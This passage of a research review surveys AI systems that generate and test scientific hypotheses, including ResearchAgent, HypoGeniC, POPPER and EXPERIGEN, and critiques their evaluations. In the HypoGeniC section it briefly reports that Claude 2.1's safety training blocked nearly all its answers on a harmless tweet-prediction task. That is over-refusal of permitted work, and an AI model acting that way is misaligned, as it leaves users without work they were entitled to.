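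BLINK also made mistakes. For a core paper on small language models, often abbreviated "LMs", the list included "London, Midland and Scottish Railway" and "Lumen (unit)". The fly paper's list included "Virtual Network Computing", probably because biologists shorten "ventral nerve cord" to VNC. Baek and colleagues present the fly example as a success and credit the idea to two retrieved entities, CRISPR and the Drosophila Genetic Reference Panel. But GPT-4 might have suggested CRISPR without retrieval, since it is a standard tool in fly genetics, and the published idea never mentions the panel.

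### Fifteen reviewers

Once there is a draft, 15 reviewing agents read it. Each is the same language model with a different instruction, and each considers one part of the idea on one criterion:

| Part | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Problem | clarity, relevance, originality, feasibility, significance |
| Method | clarity, validity, rigorousness, innovativeness, generalizability |
| Experiment | clarity, validity, robustness, feasibility, reproducibility |

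An agent returns a short review, suggestions and a score from 1 to 5. The writing model uses these to revise that part, and the cycle repeats.

To bring GPT-4's scores closer to human ones, Baek and colleagues had researchers score ten ideas on each criterion. They then showed GPT-4 the scored ideas and had it describe what each score from 1 to 5 means. For originality, it defined a 2 as a slight variation on known studies and a 4 as a problem that differs clearly from existing work. With these descriptions, the spread of GPT-4's scores looked much more like that of the human scores. This is a weak form of agreement, because two judges can give the same number of fours and fives to different ideas.

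The quality scores rose over the first rounds of review and levelled off after three, which Baek and colleagues attribute to diminishing returns. Li and Chen (2026) note in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that no experimental results or further papers enter the loop after the first draft. The writer and the reviewers are the same model reading the same abstracts, so the reviewers probably run out of useful things to add. The scale also leaves little room for improvement, since the average scores were already above 4 out of 5.

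Searching for new papers may not remove the limit. The system in *Nova* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) searches for more literature in every round, but it too stopped producing more new ideas after three rounds.

The final text shows signs of the rewriting. The description of one published method begins with a promise of refinements "to address the requirements for innovativeness, clarity, and generalizability", three of the reviewers' five criteria. It then introduces a component called IMKO as "an advanced evolution of SMKI". The final version does not explain SMKI, which seems to come from an earlier draft. Revisions like these respond to the reviewers but tell a reader little about how to build the system.

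### How experts and GPT-4 scored the ideas

Baek and colleagues sampled 300 core papers with more than 20 citations each. They chose papers published after 1 May 2023 because GPT-4's training text ended that April. Open-ended ideas have no ground truth, so they compared three versions of the system: the full one, one without entities, and one that saw only the core paper.

GPT-4 judged the ideas by scoring them and by choosing the better of two. Ten researchers in computer science, medicine and biology did the same for ideas built on their own papers, evaluating 150 ideas in full. Authors are well placed to notice that a proposal is old or unworkable, but they may also favor ideas that extend their own work. Baek and colleagues also tried raters from outside the field, which worked less well.

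The full system came out ahead on every criterion with both the experts and GPT-4. Two experts rated a fifth of the ideas, which allows a comparison between people as well as between people and the model:

| Measure | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: expert and expert | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Scores: expert and GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Choices between two ideas: expert and expert | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
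| Choices between two ideas: expert and GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The figures for scores are rank correlations, which are 1 if two judges put the ideas in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The figures for choices are values of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

GPT-4 agreed with an expert at least as well as a second expert did when choosing between two ideas, but less well when scoring ideas one at a time. Agreement was lowest on experiment designs. Baek and colleagues think such designs are a matter of taste, but the low agreement could also mean that reading a design is a poor way to find out whether it would work. The ideas also came from three versions of one system, some of which had seen far more literature than others, so some differences between ideas may have been easy to spot.

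In a further test, the researchers compared ResearchAgent with SciMON on the five criteria for problems:

| System | Clarity | Relevance | Originality | Feasibility | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciMON | 4.04 | 4.37 | 4.56 | 3.98 | 4.15 |
| ResearchAgent | 4.11 | 4.88 | 4.77 | 4.05 | 4.81 |

The largest gaps are in significance and relevance, and the two systems are almost level on clarity and feasibility. The comparison's design favours ResearchAgent because its instruction for writing a problem lists the judge's five criteria, which are originality, clarity, feasibility, relevance and significance. Its reviewing agents then push each draft towards the same criteria, while SciMON's revisions aim only at novelty.

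### Where the gain came from

Baek and colleagues also removed the references and the entities in turn, or replaced them with random ones, and had GPT-4 score the results:

| Version | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.18 |
| Random entities | 4.41 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| No entities | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Random references | 4.35 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| No references | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
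| Neither | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.92 |

With only the core paper, the system scored 4.20 for problems. Everything that the references and entities added came to 0.32 of a point.

For problems, adding retrieved entities raised the score by 0.17 over having none, and adding random entities raised it by 0.06, about a third as much. For experiments, random entities produced 0.11 of the 0.16 gain, about two thirds. So a good part of the benefit did not depend on choosing relevant concepts. Picking entities by embedding similarity instead of the co-occurrence formula also made little difference, with scores of 4.49, 4.34 and 4.16. The differences are small and the table has no margins of error, so the 0.06 could be noise. But random references also beat none in all three columns, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

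Baek and colleagues suggest that random concepts help because the model ignores most of the irrelevant material and occasionally gets something out of it. Alternatively, unrelated concepts may make the model follow the core paper less closely. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, found a similar effect when they gave models less information. They had five language models propose methods for 12 scientific tasks, sometimes with the full task description and sometimes with a much vaguer one. With the vaguer description, the models repeated themselves less (0.955 against 0.926 on a measure of originality), and a judge rated the ideas as less obvious (0.713 against 0.609). The best proposals also performed slightly better when the researchers ran them, but the difference was within the margin of error. Nobody has tested whether following the core paper less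 closely explains ResearchAgent's result.

The gain also depended on the model. References and entities raised the problem score of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 3.76 to 4.18, a larger gain than GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's score barely changed (3.56 to 3.58), and Mixtral's fell slightly. Baek and colleagues suggest that the weaker models struggle to connect concepts across papers. Llama 3 does not fit that explanation well, because it was among the smallest models they tried.

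### One model as writer, reviewer and judge

GPT-4 wrote the ideas, reviewed them and gave the final scores. The reviewing agents and the judge also used the same instructions and criteria, so each round of revision fitted the ideas to the final test. A rise in the score over three rounds therefore shows that GPT-4 can revise a text to suit GPT-4, but it is much weaker evidence that the idea improved.

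Some of the findings hold despite this objection. The full system still beat its cut-down versions when the researchers switched the review loop off, so the gain from references and entities does not depend on the loop. The experts, who had no part in the loop, also preferred the full system. These results suggest that GPT-4 wrote better-looking proposals when it had more papers to read. But the main baselines were all versions of ResearchAgent, and none of the comparisons included an idea from a human researcher, whereas SciMON's raters compared its ideas with published ones.

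ResearchAgent did less well in a comparison by Hu and colleagues. They ran it, Nova and two other systems on 170 papers about language models, generating 100 ideas per system for each paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the ideas in pairs, and ten experts ranked a sample. ResearchAgent ranked third of the four systems in both evaluations by its share of top-rated ideas. However, Hu and colleagues developed Nova, and they rebuilt ResearchAgent's store of entities themselves. Their test also required large batches of ideas from a system that Baek and colleagues had designed to develop one idea at a time.

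Nobody carried out any of the ideas in the original study, and the fly proposal has a flaw that people can miss when they only read an idea. It calls for mapping the brains of individual flies, testing the flies on learning tasks, and then mapping their brains again after genetic changes. Current methods require cutting the brain into thin slices for an electron microscope, so a fly cannot be tested after its brain is mapped. The experiment could be redesigned around separate groups of closely related flies, but the published version does not address the problem, even though one of the reviewing agents scores feasibility.

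Baek and colleagues acknowledge that ResearchAgent may hallucinate ideas, that retrieved papers only partly prevent this, and that testing the ideas by experiment is "essential to truly accelerate scientific research".

### Feedback from results

Later systems changed the feedback that drives a revision, the way the software organises the literature, and the number of ideas it keeps.

To show what feedback from an experiment can do, Li and Chen traced how researchers had revised real ideas. One team wanted to train a model to turn tables into sentences using only a few hundred examples. Their first design, a network that could either copy words from the table or generate its own, copied well but wrote ungrammatical sentences. They concluded that copying is easy to learn from little data but fluent writing is not, so they kept the copying half and replaced the other half with a language model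 already trained on English text. A reviewer who read only the first proposal could not have known which half would fail.

By late 2025 several systems ran experiments and used the results to produce the next ideas, but often after simplifying those results. Dolphin, for example, labels each tested idea as an improvement, no change or a decline, and passes the label to the next round without the numbers. Li and Chen compared 35 research agents and found none that records each change to an idea together with the evidence and reasoning behind it.

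Li and Chen have not shown that such a record leads to better ideas. In a pilot on three starting ideas, a judge preferred the results of a ResearchAgent-style review loop to those of their own method all three times. The review loop had generated more than twice as much text. They draw no conclusion from so few cases, and they also blame the judge, a language model that read only the final text. In ten of the 26 pairs in a separate study, such a judge preferred an untested rewrite to the version that researchers had carried out.

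### More literature and more candidates

ResearchAgent takes its papers from the citation network and does not search again. Nova has the model write a search plan for each idea, read the papers it finds and use them to revise the idea. It starts with 15 ideas per core paper. In each of three rounds, it generates ten new ideas from every existing one and keeps three, which gives 15 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 405. It then groups these into 100 clusters and develops one idea from each. Hu and colleagues counted 3.4 times as many distinct novel ideas with the planned search as without it.

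Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FIG-MAC*, replaced the store of entities with a graph of 26,917 papers, broken down into research questions and solutions. The graph can link a solution in one paper to a question it may have inspired in another, even if neither paper cites the other. This is closer to Swanson's method than a list of co-occurring terms is. Three reviewing agents then assess each hypothesis for technical soundness, practicality and ethics. FIG-MAC beat the best competitor by a wide margin on a novelty measure that the researchers defined themselves (0.535 against 0.345), but only narrowly on novelty scores from a language-model judge (8.7 against 8.5 out of 10), which the results table labels "expert ratings".

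When a system produces hundreds of ideas, choosing among them is most of the work. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave each agent the publication record of one of the core paper's real authors. A language model then compared the agents' ideas in pairs over a five-round tournament, picking the better idea from each pair.

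Chen and Zhang also had a language model compare ideas from their system with ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. On average, the generated ideas won 2.2 of five comparisons against accepted papers and 2.7 of five against rejected ones. Accepted papers won 3.3 of five against rejected ones, so the model had some ability to recognise quality. The generated ideas had already won at least three of five rounds in an earlier tournament, whereas the rejected papers were a random sample. The result therefore shows only that the model rated the system's better ideas, not its typical ones, slightly above the average rejected paper.

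Other developers have trained the judge or the generator instead of relying on instructions. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists Spark, which has a judge trained on 600,000 conference reviews, and DeepInnovator, a model trained to predict the next idea in a line of research.

Xu and colleagues ran 40,733 proposals as code, recorded how well each performed, and trained a selector to separate the top 5% from the rest. On 5,783 other proposals, the selector could discard half and still keep 82% of the top 5%. Judges that worked from instructions alone kept fewer. Both sets of proposals addressed the same 12 tasks, so the selector may have learned what works on those tasks more than how to recognise a good idea. The approach also needs tasks that a computer can score, which rules out the fly experiment.

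### Ideas built from general laws

All these systems look for ideas in what other papers have proposed. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an observation and looks for general laws that would explain it. It is based on the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that to explain something is to show that it follows logically from general laws and particular conditions. For example, a puddle froze last night because water freezes below 0°C (the law) and the temperature fell to −5°C (the condition). Hempel called this the deductive-nomological model, hence the "DN" in the system's name.

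The system gives a language model a paper and has it identify the phenomenon to explain and the process that produces it. The model then lists the general properties involved in that process, such as the frequency of words in a language, and proposes laws that relate them. It scores each law on relevance, logic, feasibility and whether anyone has already used it to explain the phenomenon, then builds a new explanation from each of the highest-scoring laws.

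Lin and colleagues tested the system on three famous machine-learning papers. Four language models produced 60 ideas from laws and 12 by direct prompting, and three human experts and four language models rated them all. Both groups rated the law-based ideas higher on average. The researchers also report that the best of five law-based ideas beat the single direct one, but the best of five would usually beat a single attempt even if the method made no difference. They adapted their rating criteria partly from ResearchAgent's and describe their study as a comparison with it, but the results they report compare the system with direct prompting.

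Unlike Baek and colleagues, they implemented two of the ideas. The first changes how a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, relates the words in a text to each other. It should need fewer calculations on long texts, but their version ran more slowly than the standard one. The second stores separate vectors only for common words and computes vectors for rare words from their spelling. One variant kept its accuracy on a word-analogy test with far fewer parameters and did better on rare words, but another trained poorly.

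The laws explained less than the theory requires. For the paper that introduced residual learning, a way of training very deep networks, one of the highest-ranked "laws" was residual learning itself. Lin and colleagues describe Heaps' law, the basis of the rare-word idea, as a ranking of words by frequency, but that is Zipf's law. Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows with text length. They concede that language models often cannot distinguish a law of nature from a pattern that merely happens to hold in the literature.

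## Hypotheses drawn from data and tested with statistics (2024 to 2026)

SciMON, ResearchAgent and their successors mostly began with published papers. Other systems begin with observations, such as a set of hotel reviews, half of them fake, and propose explanations for a pattern in the data. Researchers can check these hypotheses immediately by testing whether they also hold for reviews the system was not given.

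*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) describes an early version of this approach. The two economists trained a neural network to predict, from a defendant's police photograph alone, whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The network detected something in the faces that mattered to judges, but its output was only a number. So the economists altered photographs to change the prediction, showed people the results in pairs and asked them to describe the difference. One description was "well-groomed", and judges did jail well-groomed defendants less often. That study relied on people to put the hypotheses into words, but language models can write hypotheses themselves, at least when the data are text.

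### How HypoGeniC works

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes HypoGeniC, a program that generates hypotheses from labelled examples, such as hotel reviews labelled genuine or fake, or pairs of headlines for the same article labelled by which drew more clicks. Each hypothesis is a sentence about what separates the labels, such as "reviews that mention a wedding or another special occasion are more likely to be genuine." To test it, a language model reads the hypothesis with an example and predicts the label.

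The program goes through up to 200 examples as follows:

1. The model reads ten examples and writes a first set of hypotheses. These go into a bank that holds either 3 or 20.
2. For each further example, the model makes a separate prediction with each of the highest-scoring hypotheses (2 from the small bank, 10 from the large one), and the software updates their scores.
3. If too many of those predictions are wrong, the example goes into a store of hard cases. The limit starts low and rises, so the bank changes quickly at first and more slowly later.
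4. When the store holds ten cases, the model writes new hypotheses to account for them. The software scores the newcomers, keeps the best of old and new, and empties the store.

The score comes from research on the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have had few tries:

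score = accuracy + α √(log t / n)

Here n is the number of examples on which the program has tried the hypothesis, t is the number of examples it has gone through, and α, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much the score favors hypotheses with few trials. Suppose that after 100 examples, the program has tried hypothesis A on 80 and got 65% right, and has tried hypothesis B on 10 and got 60% right. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.65 + 0.12 = 0.77 and B scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so B ranks higher and is sure of more trials. If B had instead been tried on 80 examples with the same accuracy, it would score 0.72 and rank below A.

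### What the accuracy figures show

All three language models in the study found the rule in an artificial task where customers always buy shoes that match their shirt. But Mixtral scored 98% because it sometimes ignored the rule and chose a random colour for "variety".

The real tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, pick the headline with more clicks and pick the tweet with more retweets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Three examples" means that the model was given three labelled cases and no hypotheses. Guessing would score about 50%.

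| Model | Method | Fake reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | three examples | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | HypoGeniC | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral | three examples | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| Mixtral | HypoGeniC | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | three examples | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | HypoGeniC | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on 200 examples | none | 84.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 |

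Most of these figures have a margin of error of about five and a half points. Claude 2.1 and Mixtral clearly improve on fake reviews, but no model clearly improves on headlines. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 24.9 points on tweets, but most of it comes from Claude 2.1, whose safety training blocked nearly all its answers when it was given only examples. The average gain for the other two models is 6.5 points. The HypoGeniC figures are the best results from all the settings the researchers tried, so a user who had to choose one setting in advance would probably do a little worse.

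Zhou and colleagues also calculated the share of test cases for which at least one hypothesis in the bank gave the right answer. It was between 84% and 89%, which they take as a sign that the hypotheses are good. But if three people each answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, at least one of them would be right 87.5% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on the model that applies the hypotheses. Hypotheses written by GPT-3.5 gave 57.3% accuracy on fake reviews when GPT-3.5 applied them and 75.3% when Claude 2.1 did. A second set of reviews, from other cities and websites, gives better evidence for the hypotheses, because a pattern that holds across sources is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a small language model that learns the task directly from examples, fell from 84.0% on the first set to 73.0% on the second, while that of Claude 2.1 with HypoGeniC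 rose from 70.0% to 74.7%.

Zhou and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies of the same datasets and found support for 5 of 11 hypotheses about fake reviews. They found no earlier mention of the other six, including the one about weddings. One of the six, that mentioning future travel plans suggests a review is genuine, seems to conflict with an earlier finding that the word "future" is more common in fake reviews. Counting words cannot distinguish a future trip from a vow never to return in future, which Zhou and colleagues think may explain the conflict.

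### Adding findings from papers

HypoGeniC scores hypotheses only by their accuracy on the data at hand, so it can discard one that would hold more widely. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), mostly from the group that built HypoGeniC, had a language model summarise relevant papers and tried different ways of combining the summaries with the data.

One version, HypoRefine, shows the model the summaries along with the first examples. Whenever the model writes new hypotheses from hard cases, it revises them several times, alternating between those cases and the summaries. Another version uses the papers and the data separately to build a bank of 20 hypotheses, half from each source.

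The researchers tested these versions with two models on five datasets, and measured accuracy on material from a different source. They report that combining literature and data beat data alone by an average of 3.37 points and literature alone by 15.75. The 3.37 figure uses the best of three combined versions for each dataset and model. Using the same version throughout, the union of the literature bank with HypoGeniC's, would have beaten HypoGeniC by an average of 1.9 points and done worse in three of the ten pairs of dataset and model.

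Papers helped least with detecting stories written by AI. In one test, GPT-4o-mini was given example stories by Llama and then had to identify stories it had written itself. Hypotheses from data alone reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for HypoRefine and 49% for hypotheses from papers alone, which is about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues think that papers on AI text describe few features a reader could look for, so revising the data-driven hypotheses to fit those papers made the hypotheses worse.

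They also tested whether the hypotheses help people. Sixty volunteers judged texts, and some of them saw three of the generated hypotheses beside the texts. A typical hypothesis for stories was that human writers sound more conversational. Accuracy rose from 58.9% without the hypotheses to 73.1% with them for AI-written stories (p = 0.01), and from 57.1% to 64.6% for fake reviews (p = 0.04). This is direct evidence that the hypotheses are useful, and few of the literature-based systems have such evidence. But the control group got no advice, so the study cannot show whether the generated hypotheses are better than a short list of tips from a specialist.

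A separate group of 30 people with graduate degrees in social science rated hypotheses about fake reviews. They found those from NotebookLM, a Google product that works from documents, about as novel as HypoRefine's (3.01 against 2.85 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance) but less plausible (3.65 against 4.21). NotebookLM's hypotheses also predicted poorly. Liu and colleagues point out that novelty is easier when a hypothesis does not have to be plausible.

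### HypoBench: data with a known answer

Accuracy on real data cannot show how many patterns a system missed, because nobody knows all the reasons one headline, for example, does better than another. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines seven real tasks with five synthetic ones, for which the researchers wrote the answers themselves.

To make a synthetic task, the researchers choose some hidden features and a rule that turns them into an outcome. A language model then writes texts that express the features. In one task, the features are political positions, the rule converts them into a vote, and the texts are social media posts. A system given only the posts and votes has to identify the positions before it can work out how they determine the vote.

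The score is the share of true features that the system found, multiplied by the average accuracy of its descriptions of their effects. If a rule has four features, a system finds three, and a language-model judge rates its descriptions of those at 1, 1 and 0.4, the score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, or 60%.

With HypoGeniC, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the four models on rules that used one feature, at 93.8%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0%. Rules that combined two features, such as admitting students who have both an A in maths and a publication, were no harder. When rules combined three or four features, every model's score fell sharply, and the best was 38.8%. Adding irrelevant features or random errors in the outcomes had a similar effect. The errors reduced DeepSeek's score to 40.0%.

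The models succeeded at the easy levels partly by guessing. On the tasks about college admission and shoe sales, they recovered more than half of the simplest rules without seeing any data, because the rules matched what a sensible person would expect. When Liu and colleagues reversed the admission rules, so that an F in maths got students admitted, most models still found simple rules from the data. On the more complicated reversed rules, the average score fell below 15%. Such a system is therefore weakest on complicated patterns that contradict what people already believe, which is where science would gain most from it.

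The score counts the true features that a system finds but does not penalize false ones, so a system can list many guesses without losing points. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed fairly well with human raters on a sample of 100 cases, though less well than the humans agreed with each other. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so 38.8% is a poor guide to what current models would score.

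On the real tasks, a small Llama model that learned directly from the examples reached 84.7% on new cases from the same source, 8.7 points ahead of the best bank of written hypotheses. On material from other sources, the two were about equal, at 77.3% and 78.0%. Part of the small model's lead was therefore probably specific to the original source, but some of it may reflect real patterns that no hypothesis in the bank described.

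### POPPER: evidence from several tests

A language model's accuracy when using a hypothesis tests it only indirectly. Researchers more commonly test a hypothesis by calculating how easily chance alone could produce the observed result. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system that automates this kind of testing. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses.

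POPPER does not write the main hypothesis. Someone supplies it, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. What POPPER tries to refute is the opposite statement, the null hypothesis that the gene has no such role. It works in rounds:

1. A design agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true, and a test for it. The agent sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables but not the data.
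2. Another language model checks whether the test is relevant. If not, the design agent has to propose a different one.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.
4. The software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds. If the product is large enough, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it goes on to another round, up to a limit.

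An e-value resembles the payout on a bet of one coin against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the payout averages at most one coin, so nobody can expect to profit. A large payout is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false. POPPER uses the conversion

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. When there is no effect, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of this expression over that range is 1, as the definition requires. The published example fits κ = 0.5, which simplifies the formula to e = 1 / (2√p):

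| p-value | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-value | 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 15.8 |

Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, which keeps the error rate at or below α. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 20. Two tests with p = 0.01 each have an e-value of 5, so their product of 25 is enough.

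When there is no effect, the average product stays at or below 1, whenever the software decides to stop. At most one run in twenty can therefore reach the threshold of 20, because a larger share would be enough to push the average above 1. Ordinary p-values don't give this protection when a researcher keeps testing until a result looks significant. The drawback is that single results count for less. One test on its own would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20, and any test with a p-value above 0.25 lowers the product.

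Huang and colleagues give this run for ZAP70:

| Round | Question | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway in immune cells? | none | none |
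| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The e-value for round 4 is about 23, and 2.67 × 23 is about 61, twice the published total. The software apparently took the cautious approach of counting the failed third round as a test with p = 1, which halves the product. The published total still exceeds the threshold of 10 that the researchers used in their experiments, where they allowed a 10% error rate.

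The researchers tested POPPER on 20 true hypotheses about two immune proteins, taken from a gene-editing screen, and on 86 hypotheses from *DiscoveryBench*, a collection of tasks derived from published papers. To get false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no relationships remained.

| Test set | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% |
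| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

When the researchers combined the p-values by Fisher's method, an older technique that assumes independent tests, POPPER accepted between 17% and 31% of the false hypotheses. Nine computational biologists who did the interleukin-2 task by hand had error rates similar to POPPER's and took almost ten times as long, although nine people are too few to detect a modest difference. The choice of language model made a large difference, and POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses when it used Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

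### What the error rate covers

POPPER's guarantee assumes that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test is also true. Its own ZAP70 example may break this assumption. Round 2 tested for a correlation across tissues, but two genes that are both active in immune cells will be correlated across tissues even if neither regulates the other. A strong correlation would then refute "no correlation" without refuting "no regulation", and the product would grow even though the main null hypothesis could still be true.

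The relevance check is meant to catch such cases. Without it, POPPER accepted 34% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. But the check is too lenient. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and found 77% strongly implied by the main hypothesis, while the model found 85%.

The measured error rates could not reveal this problem, because the false hypotheses were made by shuffling the columns, which removes all correlations. Hypotheses that are false even though a correlation exists are harder cases, and they are common in biology. The experiments do not show how many of them POPPER would accept.

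### EXPERIGEN: writing and testing in one loop

HypoGeniC writes hypotheses but checks them only by prediction. POPPER runs statistical tests but needs a supplied hypothesis and tabular data. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, combined hypothesis generation and statistical testing in EXPERIGEN, which works directly on texts and images.

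One agent, the Generator, reads a summary of the data and proposes a hypothesis unlike those already accepted. A second agent, the Experimenter, chooses which features to measure and which other factors to hold constant. It writes code to measure features that a program can count, such as length, and uses a language model to label the rest, such as whether an argument cites evidence. It then runs the tests and returns a p-value, an effect size and suggestions. The Generator revises the hypothesis, and the cycle repeats for a limited number of steps. Hypotheses that pass go into a bank, which the Generator reads before proposing the next one.

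Revising a hypothesis can expose a misleading link, as it did in a task to predict the party of speakers in the United States Congress from speeches given between 2005 and 2007. An earlier system, HypotheSAEs, had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a strong sign of a Republican (p < 0.001). EXPERIGEN found the same link, but its Generator then proposed that the session of Congress might be responsible, and the link disappeared when the Experimenter added session to the analysis. The phrase is used mainly by the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase was associated with Democrats instead.

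Sengupta and colleagues compared the systems on ten tasks, five of them from *HypoBench*. When GPT-4o applied the hypotheses, average accuracy across all 16 test sets was 78% for EXPERIGEN, 72% for HypoGeniC and 67% for HypotheSAEs. GPT-4o with three examples and no hypotheses reached 71%, so HypoGeniC's hypotheses barely improved this newer model's accuracy. EXPERIGEN also found two to four times as many statistically significant hypotheses as the other two. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of EXPERIGEN's and 20% to 25% of the others'.

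Five professors then reviewed 25 hypotheses about what changes people's minds in online debates. They rated 88% as novel and thought most were worth pursuing. The share worth pursuing is 70% in the paper's summary and 76% in its results section, but only 76% of 25 is a whole number. The study collected 25 ratings, about one per hypothesis, so it cannot show whether the professors would have agreed. It also included no hypotheses written by people for comparison. The researchers searched the literature across all the tasks and found that about 40% of the significant hypotheses were undocumented, and the rest repeated known results.

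### Many hypotheses and many tests

An error rate of 10% applies to each hypothesis separately, and these systems produce many hypotheses. Suppose a system proposes 1,000, of which 100 are true, and POPPER tests them all with roughly its measured performance. It accepts 60 of the true hypotheses and 90 of the 900 false ones, so three in five accepted hypotheses are false even though each test has the intended error rate. Huang and colleagues leave control of this proportion, the false discovery rate, to future work.

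HypoGeniC has a milder form of the problem. It first scores a new hypothesis on about 20 examples, and about six in 100 worthless hypotheses would get at least 14 right by luck. Scoring on later examples removes most of these, and the final test on unseen data measures how much accuracy remains.

EXPERIGEN uses a stricter significance threshold when it allows more revisions. With five steps, a hypothesis must reach p < 0.01 instead of p < 0.05. The threshold does not account for the number of starting ideas, so 100 worthless ideas could still yield up to five accepted ones. For the comparison with other systems, the researchers retested the hypotheses on held-out data with a further correction, which should remove most of the chance results. It would not remove "unanimous consent", because the held-out data come from the same lopsided sessions.

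The agents also choose their own tests. If an analyst runs five independent tests on data with no effect and reports only the lowest p-value, there is a 23% chance that it falls below 0.05. POPPER guards against this by hiding the data from its design agent. But its execution agent looks at the data before choosing a statistical test, and the proof of the error rate assumes it has not seen the data. Choosing a test to suit the shape of the data is normal practice and probably does little harm. Misinterpreted p-values are more worrying. They were the most common cause in the researchers' own review of failed runs, at 36%. In EXPERIGEN, the Experimenter explores the data freely and picks the control variables, so its p-values are better used to filter ideas than read as exact probabilities.

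### Prediction and explanation

A hypothesis can predict an outcome well without explaining it. If genuine reviews mention weddings more often than fake ones, that pattern helps detect fakes only until the people writing them learn of it and start mentioning weddings too. EXPERIGEN's control variables help separate causes from coincidences, but only for factors that somebody recorded. In the debate data, for example, people who were among the first to reply changed the post author's mind 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. Authors may be more open to persuasion at the start, or the forum's most practised debaters may also tend to reply first. If the second explanation is right, replying sooner would not make a poor debater more persuasive.

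An experiment can settle such questions, because random assignment separates the suspected cause from other factors. Sengupta and colleagues ran one with a large consumer company to test EXPERIGEN's hypothesis that more people fill in a website's sign-up form when it is centred and has a soft shadow. The company showed half of its visitors a page with such a form, which brought in 15,100 sign-ups, against 3,400 for the old page. This is strong evidence that the new design works, but the experiment cannot show whether the position or the shadow was responsible, because the design combined them. It is also only one success from a system that produces many hypotheses.

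Benchmarks have begun to test for this. *HypoBench* varies the noise, the number of features and the complexity of the rule, but not whether a misleading feature goes along with the true cause. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) describes a benchmark built because most earlier tests of this kind do not specify the mechanism behind the data. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces *OpenHypBench*, which generates data from known causes. Its cases include Simpson's reversals, in which a trend in the whole dataset reverses within each group, and effects that pass through an intermediate variable. Because the causes are known, the benchmark can mark a hypothesis wrong when it names the right variables but misstates the direction or the conditions.

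Sometimes the available data cannot distinguish between two explanations. For example, the speed of an enzyme reaction might be 100S / (50 + S), where S is the concentration of the starting material. At concentrations of 1 and 2, the speeds are 1.96 and 3.85. A simpler law, 2S, predicts 2 and 4, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. At a concentration of 100, the laws predict 67 and 200, so one measurement there would decide between them.

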